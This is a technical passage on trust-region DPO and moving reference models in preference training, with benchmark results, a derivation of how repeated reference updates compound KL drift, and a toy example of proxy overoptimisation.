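Moving the reference greatly improved Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Starting from a model with ordinary SFT, DPO reached 15.9% with a fixed reference, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. Starting from Meta's own instruction-tuned version, the figures were 33.9%, 43.5% and 42.8%, in the same order. The results were more mixed for Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters on dialogue and summaries. With one fixed setting for each kind of update, trust-region DPO beat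 ordinary DPO in eight of twelve comparisons judged by GPT-4 and lost the other four.

### What a moving reference does to KL divergence

The exact solution shows why the divergence from a moving reference is misleading. Suppose training reaches the optimum before each hard update. Every round then multiplies the policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{k\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

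where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original reference. This is the solution that a fixed reference would give with $\beta$ divided by $k$. The table starts from the concentrated policy, with $\beta = 1$ and true rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Round | Average reward | KL from the current reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.43 | 2.75 |

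The divergences from the current reference add up to 0.71 nats, about a quarter of the total drift. If a training log recorded only those figures, the run would look like three small steps. Comparing such a run with any other requires keeping a copy of the original reference and measuring divergence from it.

The table also shows how a moving reference can help an overfitted start. By the third round C is more likely than A, which could never happen with a fixed reference and the same $\beta$. But the risk grows in the same way. If we add response D, which is rare and worthless but overrated by the proxy, it has 98% of the probability by the third round. Moving the reference is no safer here than lowering $\beta$, and it is easier to do without noticing. Gorbatovski and colleagues explicitly describe the change as relaxing the limit on distance from the SFT model.

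In the exact theory, a moving reference only takes the policy further along the same reward-KL curve, but the experiments suggest that it can improve on that curve. The team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several values of $\beta$ and always measured KL divergence from the original SFT policy. At small divergences, ordinary DPO and trust-region DPO were equally good. At larger ones, ordinary DPO declined, while trust-region DPO kept improving and reached a higher peak. The improvement must come from how training proceeds, since the ideal solutions are the same. The quality scores are GPT-4's ratings of answers to 150 provocative prompts, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact positions of the peaks.

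These experiments began from ordinary SFT models that also served as the first reference. If that model is overfitted, moving the reference helps because it gradually removes a penalty that was preserving the wrong behaviour. If only the starting policy is overfitted and the reference is a broader model, moving the reference removes a penalty that was correcting the policy. In the toy case, a broad reference pulls the policy back towards B and C from the first step. A hard update made before the policy has recovered would replace that reference with a copy of the overfitted policy, and a soft update with $\alpha = 0.6$ would do much the same within five steps. In this case the reference should stay fixed at least until the policy has returned to the responses that SFT suppressed.
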